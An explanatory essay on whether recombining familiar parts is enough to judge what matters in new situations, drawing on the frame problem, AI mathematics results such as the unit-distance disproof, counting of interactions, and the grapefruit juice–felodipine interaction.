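# Whether recombining familiar parts is enough to judge what matters in new situations

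## What is a relevance judgment, and what is claimed about new situations?

A relevance judgment is a decision about which features of a situation bear on what to think or do, and how much. Someone who wants to cross a road makes one in about a second when she looks at how far away the next car is and how fast it is coming. She ignores the car's colour, the name of the road and the sale in the shop opposite, without having to consider each one and rule it out. She can still respond to other features if they matter. If the car has a blue light flashing on its roof, or its driver is looking down at a phone, she will probably notice and wait.

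She can do this partly because she has crossed roads before. Each of those crossings is a precedent, meaning an earlier case, real or imagined, whose handling someone has written down or remembers. A part is any feature, object, relation or concern that occurs in precedents and can occur again in new combinations, such as a fast car, a wet road or a child holding one's hand. The weight of a part is how much it counts in a relevance judgment. For example, a wet road has some weight, but less than a fast car.

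Views differ on how to judge what matters in a situation nobody has met before. On one view, a new situation breaks down into familiar parts, and whoever has learned how those parts matter can judge the new whole. On the opposing view, in some new situations it is unclear which parts matter, and no store of earlier cases can settle that question. The dispute took its modern form in artificial intelligence, where researchers had to build systems that make these judgments.

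### The frame problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the frame problem. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes it as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" think and act with a sensitivity to what is relevant in their context. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes coined the name in 1969 for a narrower problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in *The Frame Problem*. A program that reasons in formal logic needs a separate statement for nearly every property an action leaves unchanged, for instance that painting an object does not move it and that moving it does not change its color. With M actions and N properties, that makes almost M × N statements. Logicians have more or less solved this technical problem, but philosophers had meanwhile extended the name to the wider question of how a system can tell what bears on a decision without checking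 everything. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considered the two problems only superficially related. He may be right about the name, but the wider question remains either way.

In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1984) illustrated the difficulty of judging relevance with a story about three robots. Each has to get its spare battery, which sits on a wagon, out of a room with a time bomb. The first robot, R1, pulls the wagon out. The bomb is on the wagon too, and R1 has that fact stored but never infers that the bomb will come along. Its successor, R1D1, derives the side effects of a plan before it acts. It has just proved that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting to work out how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. The designers then build R2D1, which sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant ones. It sits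 outside the door, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

Checking a fact in order to disregard it takes as long as checking it for any other reason. Dennett concludes that a designer needs a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows". More knowledge would not have saved the robots. He supposes that R1D1 has the exact probability of every effect of its actions, such as 0.7864 that the wagon's wheels make an audible noise and 0.997 that the bomb stays on the wagon when the wagon moves. The robot still has to find the figure about the bomb among a great many others in time.

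Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, thought that supplying rules for which facts matter in which task only shifts the problem to the rules themselves. Crease (2019), in *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together*, retells the argument with the example of betting on a horse. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saw no obstacle, since a programmer could list the horse's age, its past wins and the jockey's history, and add rules for processing them. Dreyfus answered that the horse's allergies, the condition of the track or the jockey's mood may also matter, and that all of these change from race to race. The programmer can write further rules for spotting when such things matter, but then something has to recognize when those rules apply, and so on without end.

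A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this does not explain how a system could work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant to its problem. Replying that people overlook things too does not help much, because it leaves unexplained why they overlook some things and not others.

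### Borrowed relevance

These arguments were about machines that store their knowledge as sentences and have to search through them. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work differently. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, trained to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its developers don't write in facts, or rules for when to consult them. Instead, Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the network updates what it holds about each word by mixing in information from other words, in proportions that depend on the context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", this lets the network connect "it" with "class".

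The step that sets the proportions, attention, is short enough to write down. For a word *i* and every word *j* that it can draw on, the network computes a score *s*, which is high when what *i* calls for matches what *j* offers. It then turns the scores into shares:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}$$

The shares for one word add up to one, so a larger share for "class" leaves less for "student". An irrelevant word gets a share close to zero. The network still scores it, but this takes a fixed amount of arithmetic and no search through a list of facts about the world. In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Shakeri (2026) grants that attention appears to escape Dreyfus's regress, since it picks out relevant features without rules for finding rules. He objects instead that the network computes relevance without caring about it.

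Attention shares are not yet relevance judgments. They govern which words help to predict the next one, and whether the finished answer picks out the right features of somebody's actual problem is a further question. (Engineers also speak of the "weights" of a network, meaning its adjustable numbers. The weight of a part is something else, and shows only in the judgments.)

A model's sense of what matters comes mostly from people, through two stages of the training that Millière and Buckner describe. In the first stage, the network learns from text, often trillions of words of it. Someone who writes up a road accident mentions the speed and the rain but not the dent in the door, so a network that gets better at predicting such reports also gets better at predicting what their writers found worth mentioning. In the second stage, developers adjust the network with sample answers and with rankings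 in which people mark the answers they prefer. The user also contributes, because the way she phrases her question shows what she thinks the problem is about.

Dreyfus said that the real problem was knowing which facts were relevant, not storing millions of them. In *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs reply that language models seem to know this, in a practical sense of "know", in many situations, though not in all. They do not credit the models with understanding. They argue that human language use is full of patterns, which a model recombines much as someone makes a collage from cuttings.

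Borrowed relevance is a system's sense of what matters when that sense comes from human text and users, not from anything at stake for the system. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue that real relevance is impossible for a system with nothing at stake. A similar idea appears in an older debate about whether a computer's symbols mean anything. In *Machines of Meaning*, Nunes and Antunes (2024) quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who called the interpretation of such symbols "parasitic on the fact that the symbols have meaning for us".

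A model's relevance judgments can be good even if it borrows them from human text, just as a tourist with a good guidebook may choose restaurants better than some locals do. But Durt and colleagues point to two sources of gaps in what the model borrows. Text captures only part of what people do with language, and a model favours associations that occur often, which may not be the ones that matter.

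### The sufficiency claim and its components

If a system takes its sense of what matters from earlier cases, how far beyond them can it go? Dennett gives the example of making a midnight snack of leftover turkey. Even if he seldom makes one, he has routines for spreading mayonnaise, making sandwiches and getting things out of the fridge, and he can combine them for the occasion. He called it an open question whether a well-integrated collection of routines would be enough to solve the frame problem, at least for the more mindless things he does. Minsky and Roger Schank worked on a bolder assumption, which Dennett sums up as the idea that all of life's experiences are variations on a manageable number of stock situations. The AI researcher François Chollet's later view that the world is built from few elements is similar. Dennett doubted that stock situations would be enough. He argued that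 a system relying on them copes when events go as expected but cannot recover gracefully when they don't, whereas people have a deeper understanding to fall back on.

The sufficiency claim, the general form of the idea, holds that recombining precedented parts is enough to make sound relevance judgments in new situations. It combines three claims, and some could be true while others are false.

The description claim is that familiar terms are enough to describe every new situation. The first person to find a rental scooter lying across the pavement could describe it as a small motor vehicle that nobody was using and that was in the way of pedestrians. The claim is weak, which makes it hard to refute but also of little use to its defenders. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that,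 in this vocabulary, turning off one fridge causes an astronomical number of changes. That description is correct but irrelevant. Any situation has endless correct descriptions, and the description claim gives no way to choose among them.

The weight claim is that parts keep the weights they had in precedents when they appear in new combinations. Someone choosing a restaurant for a guest who is vegetarian and uses a wheelchair may never have considered both needs together, but she knows what each requires, and each counts as much as it would alone. The restaurant must have something the guest can eat and no stairs. The claim fails for someone who has cleaned with bleach and with ammonia separately and now considers mixing them. She can describe the mixture in familiar terms, so the description claim holds. But the mixture gives off poisonous gas, so the ammonia, which had always counted in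 favour, now counts against the plan. An effect of a combination that is not the sum of the effects of its parts is called an interaction.

The selection claim is that precedents also show which parts to consider at all. They often do. A host asks a new guest about allergies because earlier dinners taught hosts to ask, though nothing about this guest suggests any. But suppose a school moves an exam from the hall to pupils' homes for the first time. Everything about the new exam is easy to describe, and noise harms candidates as much as it did in the hall. The school never considers noise, though, because all the candidates in the hall sat in the same room, so earlier exams give it no reason to ask which pupils have a quiet room at home.

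A defender of the selection claim can answer that the school has other precedents, since teachers have long known that some children have nowhere to do their homework. This answer is good as far as it goes, because the gap is obvious once someone thinks of homework. But recognizing homework as the precedent to consult is itself a relevance judgment. Jaeger and colleagues argue more generally that an organism has to turn an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one before it can apply any rule of inference. A defender may hope that with enough precedents, such as the large amount of text language models learn from, the right one comes up without a separate act of choosing. The two views differ mainly on whether this happens.

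There are two main ways to get from precedents to a new case. Compositional generalization means handling new combinations of parts after learning from other combinations of the same parts. For example, Millière and Buckner observe that any speaker who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". Analogical transfer means using what one knows about one situation, the source, to deal with another, the target, that shares its structure. It depends on structural similarity, which is likeness in the relations among objects, rather than surface similarity, which is likeness in the objects themselves and in the wording. A closed motorway lane is structurally similar to a dam on a river because both obstruct a flow that builds up behind them, though they have little surface similarity. A lake is more similar to the river on the surface but has no such build-up.

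Both ways depend on what the precedents contain, and even many precedents can leave a weight undecided. If every reliable plumber a householder has hired was both local and expensive, she cannot tell which of the two to go by when a cheap local plumber makes her an offer. Locality and price are confounded, because they always occurred together in the precedents. A related difficulty affects the distinction statisticians draw between interpolation, where a new case lies close to the training examples, and extrapolation, where it does not. Sceptics hold that language models are reliable only at interpolation. But closeness, in Millière and Buckner's definition, presupposes an appropriate notion of similarity, and which notion is appropriate depends on which features matter.

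"Unprecedented" can mean three things in this debate. A situation may be a new combination of known parts, like the dinner for that guest or the bucket under the sink. It may contain a part that appears in no precedent, as the telephone did for people who had only ever heard voices from within earshot (though a defender of the description claim will say that a voice, a distance and a bell were all familiar). Or the parts and their combination may both be old, while the answer to which parts matter is new. For decades, some people smoked in restaurants while others ate and waiters moved among them. The scene stayed the same, but people came to see the waiters' lungs as relevant. That change is now a second-order precedent, a recorded case in which people changed their minds about which features matter. Such a change is much harder to stage in an experiment than new combinations of known parts,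 which an experimenter can make up by the thousand.

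## What speaks for the claim that familiar parts are enough?

François Chollet's view that the world is built from few elements is called the kaleidoscope hypothesis, after the toy whose mirrors turn a few pieces of coloured glass into patterns that hardly ever repeat. *The Kaleidoscope Hypothesis for Education*, by the blogger caideiseach, summarizes the idea as the claim that the world's apparent complexity hides a small set of recurring "atoms of meaning". On this view, an intelligent being extracts these atoms from experience and recombines them to deal with new situations. For example, someone who lands at a foreign airport for the first time has seen signs, queues, gates and officials before, and finds the way out by recombining these familiar parts.

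Chollet held this view but denied that the language models of 2024 could do the recombining. In October of that year, he called them "a big curve fit to a very large dataset" (quoted in Willison 2024). He meant that they store and interpolate, which helps with known tasks but does little for new ones. According to Sean Carroll, who interviewed him for the podcast Mindscape, Chollet thinks language models will never be truly intelligent, although systems built on other approaches might be.

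Chollet had built a test for the missing ability in 2019, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules draw on notions nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and symmetry, but each task combines them differently. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model for most of 2024, solved about 5 per cent of the tasks. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which generates long chains of reasoning before it answers, reached 75.7 per cent within the test's cost limit. Chollet wrote that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model could, but he did not consider it generally intelligent because it still failed some very easy tasks. In a 2025 talk he kept the kaleidoscope hypothesis and said the field had moved on to systems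 that adapt while they work on a problem. His later benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of interactive games without instructions.

The case for recombination can then run as follows.

1. New situations consist of parts that occur in precedents (the description claim).
2. These parts keep the weights they had in the precedents (the weight claim).
3. Precedents also show which parts to consider (the selection claim).
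4. A system that has learned from enough human text can find the right parts and recombine them while it works on a new case.
5. Therefore such a system can judge soundly what matters in new situations.

### How much of human invention is recombination

Patent records give some support to the description claim. *Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) examined United States patents from 1790 to 2010. The patent office gives each patent one or more codes for the technologies that make the invention new. The study treated each code as a part and each set of codes as a combination, and checked which had occurred before. About 77 per cent of the patents had at least two codes. Over time, new codes became much rarer relative to the number of patents, while new combinations appeared at a steady rate. Roughly 60 per cent of patents introduced a new combination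 and 40 per cent reused an old one.

In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues examined 17.9 million scientific papers. They treated the journals that a paper cites as its parts. For every pair of journals, they compared how often papers cited the two together with how often this would happen by chance, which they estimated by shuffling the citations at random. Papers were most likely to become "hits", the 5 per cent most cited in the eight years after publication, when their references contained mostly very conventional pairs and a small share of very unusual ones. About 9 in 100 such papers became hits, nearly twice the overall rate and more than among papers with only one of these two features.

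Both studies use coarse labels to measure familiarity, though. A patent office has to file every invention under some code, and a paper can introduce a new concept while citing only journals that are often cited together. The data also leave out most failures, because inventors rarely patent the combinations they try and drop. The figures therefore show that successful novelty is usually recombination, but not how often recombination succeeds.

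### What comes along with an analogy

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, and Emmanuel Sander, a psychologist, argue in *Surfaces and Essences* (2013) that all categorization is analogy. In their view, even someone who recognizes a cup is comparing it to cups she has seen before, and concepts form through many such comparisons. If they are right, nobody faces a situation without precedent, because seeing it as anything at all means comparing it with earlier cases.

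One of their examples is Galileo, who in 1610 saw small points of light near Jupiter that changed position from night to night. Until then, "the Moon" had been the name of one object. Galileo saw the points as related to Jupiter in the way the Moon is related to the Earth, and "moon" became the name of a kind of object.

This is probably the best case for the weight claim and the selection claim together. Once the points were recognised as moons, it was clear what to find out about them, such as how long each took to orbit and when it would pass behind the planet. Nobody had to list their features and strike out the irrelevant ones, as Dennett's third robot tried to do. The same happens in ordinary life, as when a doctor first sees a patient by video. She still thinks of it as a consultation, so she asks whether anyone else is in the room. Privacy has the same weight as in her surgery, and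 she thinks of it because consultations have always called for it.

If the thesis is right, every new situation has some precedent, but not necessarily the right one. The school that moved its exam to pupils' homes had a precedent, and it was misleading. Hofstadter and Sander's account also leaves open whether familiar parts keep their weights in a new situation, which can be proven only under certain conditions.

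### A disproof made from known parts

Mathematics is the easiest place to check whether a machine can recombine familiar parts, because a proof is right or wrong and nobody can look up the answer to an open problem. The most closely studied case goes back to a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946: if someone marks *n* points on a plane, how many pairs can lie exactly one unit apart?

Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs. Erdős did better with a square grid. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so a point well inside a grid has 16 other grid points at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid by that factor turns all these distances into one unit. With better choices than 65 as the grid grows, the number of pairs reaches

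$$n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$$

for some constant *c*. The exponent sinks towards 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. The model found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ pairs, where ε is a fixed number greater than zero.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, shortened the proof and explained where its parts come from. The points of Erdős's grid are the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. They belong to one of many number systems, some of which have a higher degree, meaning roughly more dimensions. Erdős kept the system fixed and let the grid grow. The model kept the size of the region fixed, moved to systems of ever higher degree, and projected the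 points back onto the plane. The infinite sequence of systems it needed comes from work by Golod and Shafarevich in the 1960s, and coding theorists had used such sequences for decades. The gain, ε, is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in the shortened proof, but any fixed gain refutes the conjecture.

The nine mathematicians disagree somewhat about how original the counterexample was. Thomas Bloom thinks people missed it because finding it required someone to spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, think other number systems worth exploring, and know the relevant theory well. The model met all four conditions. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same group of experts would have found the counterexample in a similar time if someone had assembled them to look for one. But Arul Shankar concluded from the proof and the model's recorded reasoning that current models can have "original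 ingenious ideas". Jacob Tsimerman, who had once looked for a counterexample himself, warned that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure what is at issue. Take the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct the proof, and let *k* be its length in bits and *t* the time the expert then needs. The difficulty of the proof is about

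$$2^k + t$$

because an expert without the hint could still try every possible hint of *k* bits. Ten bits make about a thousand hints to try, and forty bits about a trillion. Gowers imagines a book of hints in which moves that often help have short codes. "Look for a counterexample" might cost a single bit. Further hints would be to generalize Erdős's grid and, as Will Sawin proposed, to let the number systems grow in degree while holding certain other quantities fixed. Gowers guesses that the whole sequence is fairly short, and that a 2015 proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz on a related problem would have needed a much longer one. He admits that he is speculating.

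His measure also shows that the argument for recombination depends on precedent to narrow the choices. Even if every part of a proof is familiar, someone still has to choose among the combinations, and each yes-or-no choice that precedent leaves open doubles the work. Precedents help by showing which moves usually work, so they mislead when the right move has seldom worked before. Gowers had thought a little about the problem himself, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture.

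### Rates of success on open problems

One celebrated result does not show how often such attempts succeed. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that most public evidence has this flaw, because people announce their successes but not their failures, and often don't disclose the number of attempts, the cost or the amount of human help. He considers First Proof a better-controlled assessment. In it, working mathematicians supplied ten research problems that they had solved but never posted online, and expert referees graded the answers of four AI systems. At least one system earned a passing grade on seven of the ten.

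*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) addressed Tao's complaint by testing models on problems that nobody had solved. Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that he considered difficult and interesting. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. It got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. Of five models, only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any, and it solved two. With larger budgets and repeated attempts it solved five, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

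One of these five proofs uses strikingly familiar parts. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and a tree is a connected graph without closed loops. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 lines contains every tree with *k* points, provided *n* is at least *k*. Astra's proof counts one quantity in two ways. Put the points in a row in every possible order, and each time count the points that a line joins to the first one. Every point comes first in (*n* − 1)! orders and contributes its number of lines each time. Since each of the *m* lines has two ends, the total is 2*m*(*n* − 1)!. A further argument, by induction, shows that the total is at most (*k* − 2)*n*! if some tree with *k* points is missing from the graph. So for such a graph

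$$2m(n-1)! \le (k-2)\,n! \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m \le \frac{(k-2)\,n}{2}$$

and a graph with more lines than that must contain every such tree. Students learn to count a quantity in two ways in their first course on the subject. Mathematicians had proved many special cases in six decades without finding this arrangement. Not all five proofs are so transparent, and Bloom expects that it will take time to understand how the hardest one relates to earlier work.

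A much larger set of results followed on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, adds that most came from a single prompt. The boldest claim concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The claimed result rules out zeros in a region where mathematicians had not been able to exclude them. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*).

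Some of these results are solid and others are not yet certain. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that about 300 results have computer-checked proofs and that other people had already done some of the work. Still, the release made a lot of progress on the Erdős problems. By 29 October, the web page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) benchmark listed 17 of its 68 problems as solved, many of them in OpenAI's release.

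Before October, observers mostly agreed that AI systems had been recombining familiar parts. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorts the results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* likewise describes even the most impressive results so far as applications of known techniques, and adds that developing new theory from scratch would be a significant step forward. In August, OpenAI presented ten results as advances on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. It is harder to tell whether the October manuscripts contain more than recombination, because experts have had little time to read them. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a famous problem may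 be solved by a small change to an existing method, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

### Which premises the evidence supports

The description claim has the strongest support, but partly because mathematics makes it almost trivially true. Every proof in Lean consists of permitted steps from agreed axioms, and Adamczewski and Bloom could include only conjectures that they could state with existing definitions or short additions to them. A computer that went through all possible sequences of steps would eventually reach every proof. So the parts were bound to be familiar, and the achievement was choosing among them within a budget.

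The results partly support the weight claim and partly count against it. The unit-distance proof relies on theorems about number systems that also hold when applied to geometry. But experience had also taught experts which approaches deserved their time, and here it misled them. Sawin shows why. The natural generalization of Erdős's grid uses some other fixed number system and lets the region grow, and it gives exactly Erdős's bound whichever system one picks. This suggests that the choice of system doesn't matter, but the key was to use a changing sequence of systems. Most of the model's recorded reasoning went into looking for a counterexample, against the common belief. A defender can answer that the model followed other precedents, since sequences of growing systems had worked in coding theory. That is plausible, but then the precedents conflicted, and something other than their number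 decided between them.

The results provide the least evidence about the selection claim. In all these cases people chose the problem and fixed in advance what would count as success. The model did have to choose its methods, and applying number theory to a question about points on a plane took a real but limited judgment of relevance. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas (the intermediate results on which a proof rests) is often much harder than proving them. Lean also rejects incomplete proofs, but no such check alerts a school that forgets to ask about quiet rooms.

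Mathematicians are finding that even their own standard of success was incomplete. Tao starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible, then adds requirements until people must also verify the solutions, explain them, absorb them and build them into the theory of the field. He argues that while proofs were scarce, solving problems usually brought these other benefits, so nobody had to spell them out. More than two dozen Fields medallists have since warned in an open letter that companies' rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematics.

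A test closer to the selection claim is whether a model can judge which parts of its own proof deserve a reader's attention. Tao finds current systems weak at this. They often explain trivial steps at length and pass quickly over the new and interesting ones. He expects them to improve considerably, but he also thinks their prose is too smooth. When a human author has struggled with a step, the text usually shows it, for example in an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn from these signs where to slow down.

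## When do familiar parts settle the judgment about a new combination?

A theorem about number systems stays true wherever a mathematician applies it, which is one reason recombination works so well in mathematics. Many other things have different effects when combined, as when ammonia mixed with bleach produces toxic gas. How well precedents guide judgment about a new combination therefore depends on how strongly its parts affect one another.

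### How many precedents a judgment needs

Suppose the receptionist at a doctor's surgery has to decide how soon the doctor should call each patient back, based on the patient's age group, complaint and current medicine. Each of these three features has ten possible values, so there are 1,000 combinations. She scores each combination from 0 (the call can wait) to 100 (send an ambulance). How many past cases does she need to know before she can score all 1,000?

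She needs the fewest if the effects simply add. Take an ordinary value of each feature as the baseline, say a patient in her thirties with a sore throat who takes no medicine, and write μ for her score. Every other age group then adds a fixed amount *a*, every other complaint a fixed amount *b*, and every other medicine a fixed amount *c*:

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_k$$

The baseline values add nothing, so each feature has nine amounts to learn. With the baseline score, that makes 1 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 28 numbers, which the receptionist can learn from 28 well-chosen cases: the baseline patient and 27 others who each differ from her in one feature. Say the baseline patient scores 5. Being over eighty raises the score to 15, a bang on the head instead of a sore throat raises it to 20, and taking a blood thinner raises it to 8, so the increases are 10, 15 and 3. A patient over eighty who takes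 a blood thinner and has banged his head then scores 5 + 10 + 15 + 3 = 33, even if the receptionist has never had such a call.

This is the weight claim in numbers. A blood thinner counts for 3 points whoever takes it and whatever has happened to them. In this case the claim is dangerously wrong, because a blood thinner makes bleeding inside the skull more likely after a knock on the head. To allow for that, the formula needs a correction for each pair of values:

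$$y_{ijk} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_k + d_{ij} + e_{ik} + f_{jk}$$

A pair that includes a baseline value needs no correction, so each of the three pairs of features needs 9 × 9 = 81 corrections. The total is 28 + 3 × 81 = 271 numbers. The weight of a part can now depend on each of the other parts, taken one at a time. The receptionist can still score patients unlike any she has dealt with, provided her past cases cover every pair that interacts.

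Even knowing how pairs combine is sometimes not enough. Many adults take aspirin when they have flu, and most children get over flu without trouble. But a child who takes aspirin during flu risks Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the brain and liver. The danger depends on age, complaint and medicine together. If any triple can need its own correction, that adds 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 corrections, for a total of 1,000. The receptionist then has to know every case, because she can't infer any one of them with certainty from the other 999.

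The gap between the three assumptions grows quickly with the number of features:

| How the features combine | Numbers to learn, 3 features | Numbers to learn, 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| Effects add | 28 | 181 |
| Pairs can interact | 271 | 15,571 |
| Any combination can be special | 1,000 | 100,000,000,000,000,000,000 |

The sufficiency claim can therefore hold even when effects do not add, but it requires that interactions involve few parts at a time and that the precedents contain those interactions. The precedents may not show whether these conditions are met. The additive formula fits the 28 cases perfectly even if it is wrong about the other 972, so the receptionist will discover the mistake only when a further case goes badly. The cases also have to vary the features separately. If every patient over eighty in her files takes a blood thinner, more files like these will not separate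 the effect of age from the effect of the medicine.

Proofs that a learning system can handle new combinations require assumptions of the same kind. *Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reviews such proofs for systems that produce images. Some earlier work assumed that each concept in a picture only adds its own contribution to the pixels, which matches the first row of the table. Later work allowed second-order terms, which roughly matches the second row. Kong, Xie and colleagues object that neither assumption captures how things in a picture, such as a beak and the rice it is pecking at, really interact.

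### A pill and a glass of juice

The well-documented interaction between grapefruit juice and felodipine, a drug that lowers blood pressure, was discovered by accident. In 1989 researchers at the University of Western Ontario wanted to know whether alcohol changes the drug's effect. According to Dartmouth Medicine, they ran a placebo-controlled crossover study, in which each of ten patients with mild hypertension received the different treatments in turn. The team had to hide the taste of the alcohol so that patients wouldn't know when they were drinking it. In Deseret News' *grapefruit juice may alter effects of drugs*, the lead author, David Bailey, recalls that he and his wife tried everything in their refrigerator one Saturday night, and only grapefruit juice worked.

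The grapefruit juice made felodipine much stronger. The published paper still had a title about alcohol, "Ethanol enhances the hemodynamic effects of felodipine", which Maskalyk lists in an article warning doctors about grapefruit. Reviewers disagree about when the researchers first measured the size of the effect. *Drug Bioavailability Enhancing Agents of Natural Origin (Bioenhancers)* reports that a follow-up test on a single volunteer found more than five times the usual amount of felodipine in the blood. *Hazardous Interactions Between Food, Herbs, and Drugs* attributes that figure to the 1989 trial itself.

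Later trials were clearer and found a smaller but still large effect. In *Interaction of citrus juices with felodipine and nifedipine* (1991), six men with borderline hypertension took felodipine with water, grapefruit juice or orange juice. With grapefruit juice, the amount of the drug reaching the bloodstream averaged 284 per cent of the amount with water, ranging from 164 to 469 per cent between the men. Their blood pressure fell further, their hearts beat faster, and they had more side effects. Orange juice had none of these effects. In *Acute effects of drinking grapefruit juice on the pharmacokinetics and dynamics*, Edgar, Bailey and colleagues (1992) estimated from nine healthy men that grapefruit juice raised the share of the dose reaching the bloodstream from 15 to 45 per cent. In *Grapefruit juice-felodipine interaction*, Bailey, Arnold and colleagues (1995) gave twelve men a slow-release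 form of the drug, and the juice roughly doubled their exposure to it.

Before 1989, researchers knew felodipine well and everybody knew grapefruit juice, but combining that knowledge would have given the wrong answer, because juice had never been a factor in decisions about this drug. The juice's effect also varies from drug to drug, so a doctor can't learn it once and apply it to every pill. In the 1991 trial, six other men took nifedipine, a related drug, and the juice raised its availability to only 134 per cent. At the level of drugs and drinks, the effect of each pair seems to have to be learned separately.

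A defender of recombination can reply that drugs and drinks are the wrong parts. The gut wall contains an enzyme, CYP3A4, that breaks down many drugs before they reach the blood. It turns felodipine into a substance that doesn't affect blood pressure, and *A Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic and Pharmacodynamic Model of the CYP3A4 Substrate Felodipine* reports that more than half of the absorbed dose is lost this way. Grapefruit juice contains furanocoumarins, compounds that disable the enzyme. *The Challenge and Importance of Integrating Drug–Nutrient–Genome Interactions in Personalized Cardiovascular Healthcare* gives two observations that support this explanation. The juice makes no difference when patients receive felodipine through a vein, which bypasses the gut, and juice without furanocoumarins makes no difference either.

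Anyone who knew both facts could have predicted the interaction, and even its approximate size. Let *g* be the share of the drug that the gut wall destroys, and *d* the share of this destruction that the drink prevents. As a rough estimate, the drink multiplies the amount that gets through by

$$R = \frac{1 - g(1-d)}{1-g}$$

If the juice disables the enzyme completely, *d* is 1 and *R* is 1/(1 − *g*). *R* should then be 3 for a drug that loses two thirds of its dose in the gut wall, as it was for felodipine in the trial by Edgar and colleagues. For a drug that loses a quarter, *R* should be 4/3, which is about what happened with nifedipine. Because every drug and drink interact by the same rule, predicting all 100 pairs of ten drugs and ten drinks takes only 20 numbers, one *g* for each drug and one *d* for each drink.

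The rule carries over to other drugs. Ciclosporin, which transplant patients take to prevent organ rejection, is not a blood pressure drug, but the same enzyme breaks it down. *Cyclosporine and Herbal Supplement Interactions* reports that grapefruit juice can raise its level by more than 60 per cent, again only when patients swallow the drug. More than 85 drugs are now known to interact with the juice.

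The reply is good, with two qualifications. First, nobody in 1989 could have looked up the crucial fact, how strongly grapefruit juice disables CYP3A4, because it came from later research prompted by the accident. Second, a prediction can fail even when it is based on the right enzyme. Coffee also inhibits CYP3A4 in the test tube. But in the trial described in *Coffee inhibition of CYP3A4 in vitro*, five volunteers had almost the same exposure to felodipine with three different coffees (13.6 to 14.6 units) as with water (13.0), while grapefruit juice raised it to 25.0.

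Whether recombination works depends on how finely someone divides the situation. "Citrus juice" is too coarse, since it puts orange juice together with grapefruit juice. *Food–Drug Interactions with Fruit Juices* suggests that orange juice is harmless to ciclosporin patients because it lacks the relevant furanocoumarins. A list of every drink with every drug is detailed enough, but nobody could test all of it. Grouping drinks by their effect on the enzyme is about right. Choosing that grouping is a relevance judgment, because someone has to think to ask what a drink does to the gut wall. The trial's designers had no reason to ask, because they were studying alcohol and used the juice only to hide it.

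### Where parts have met before

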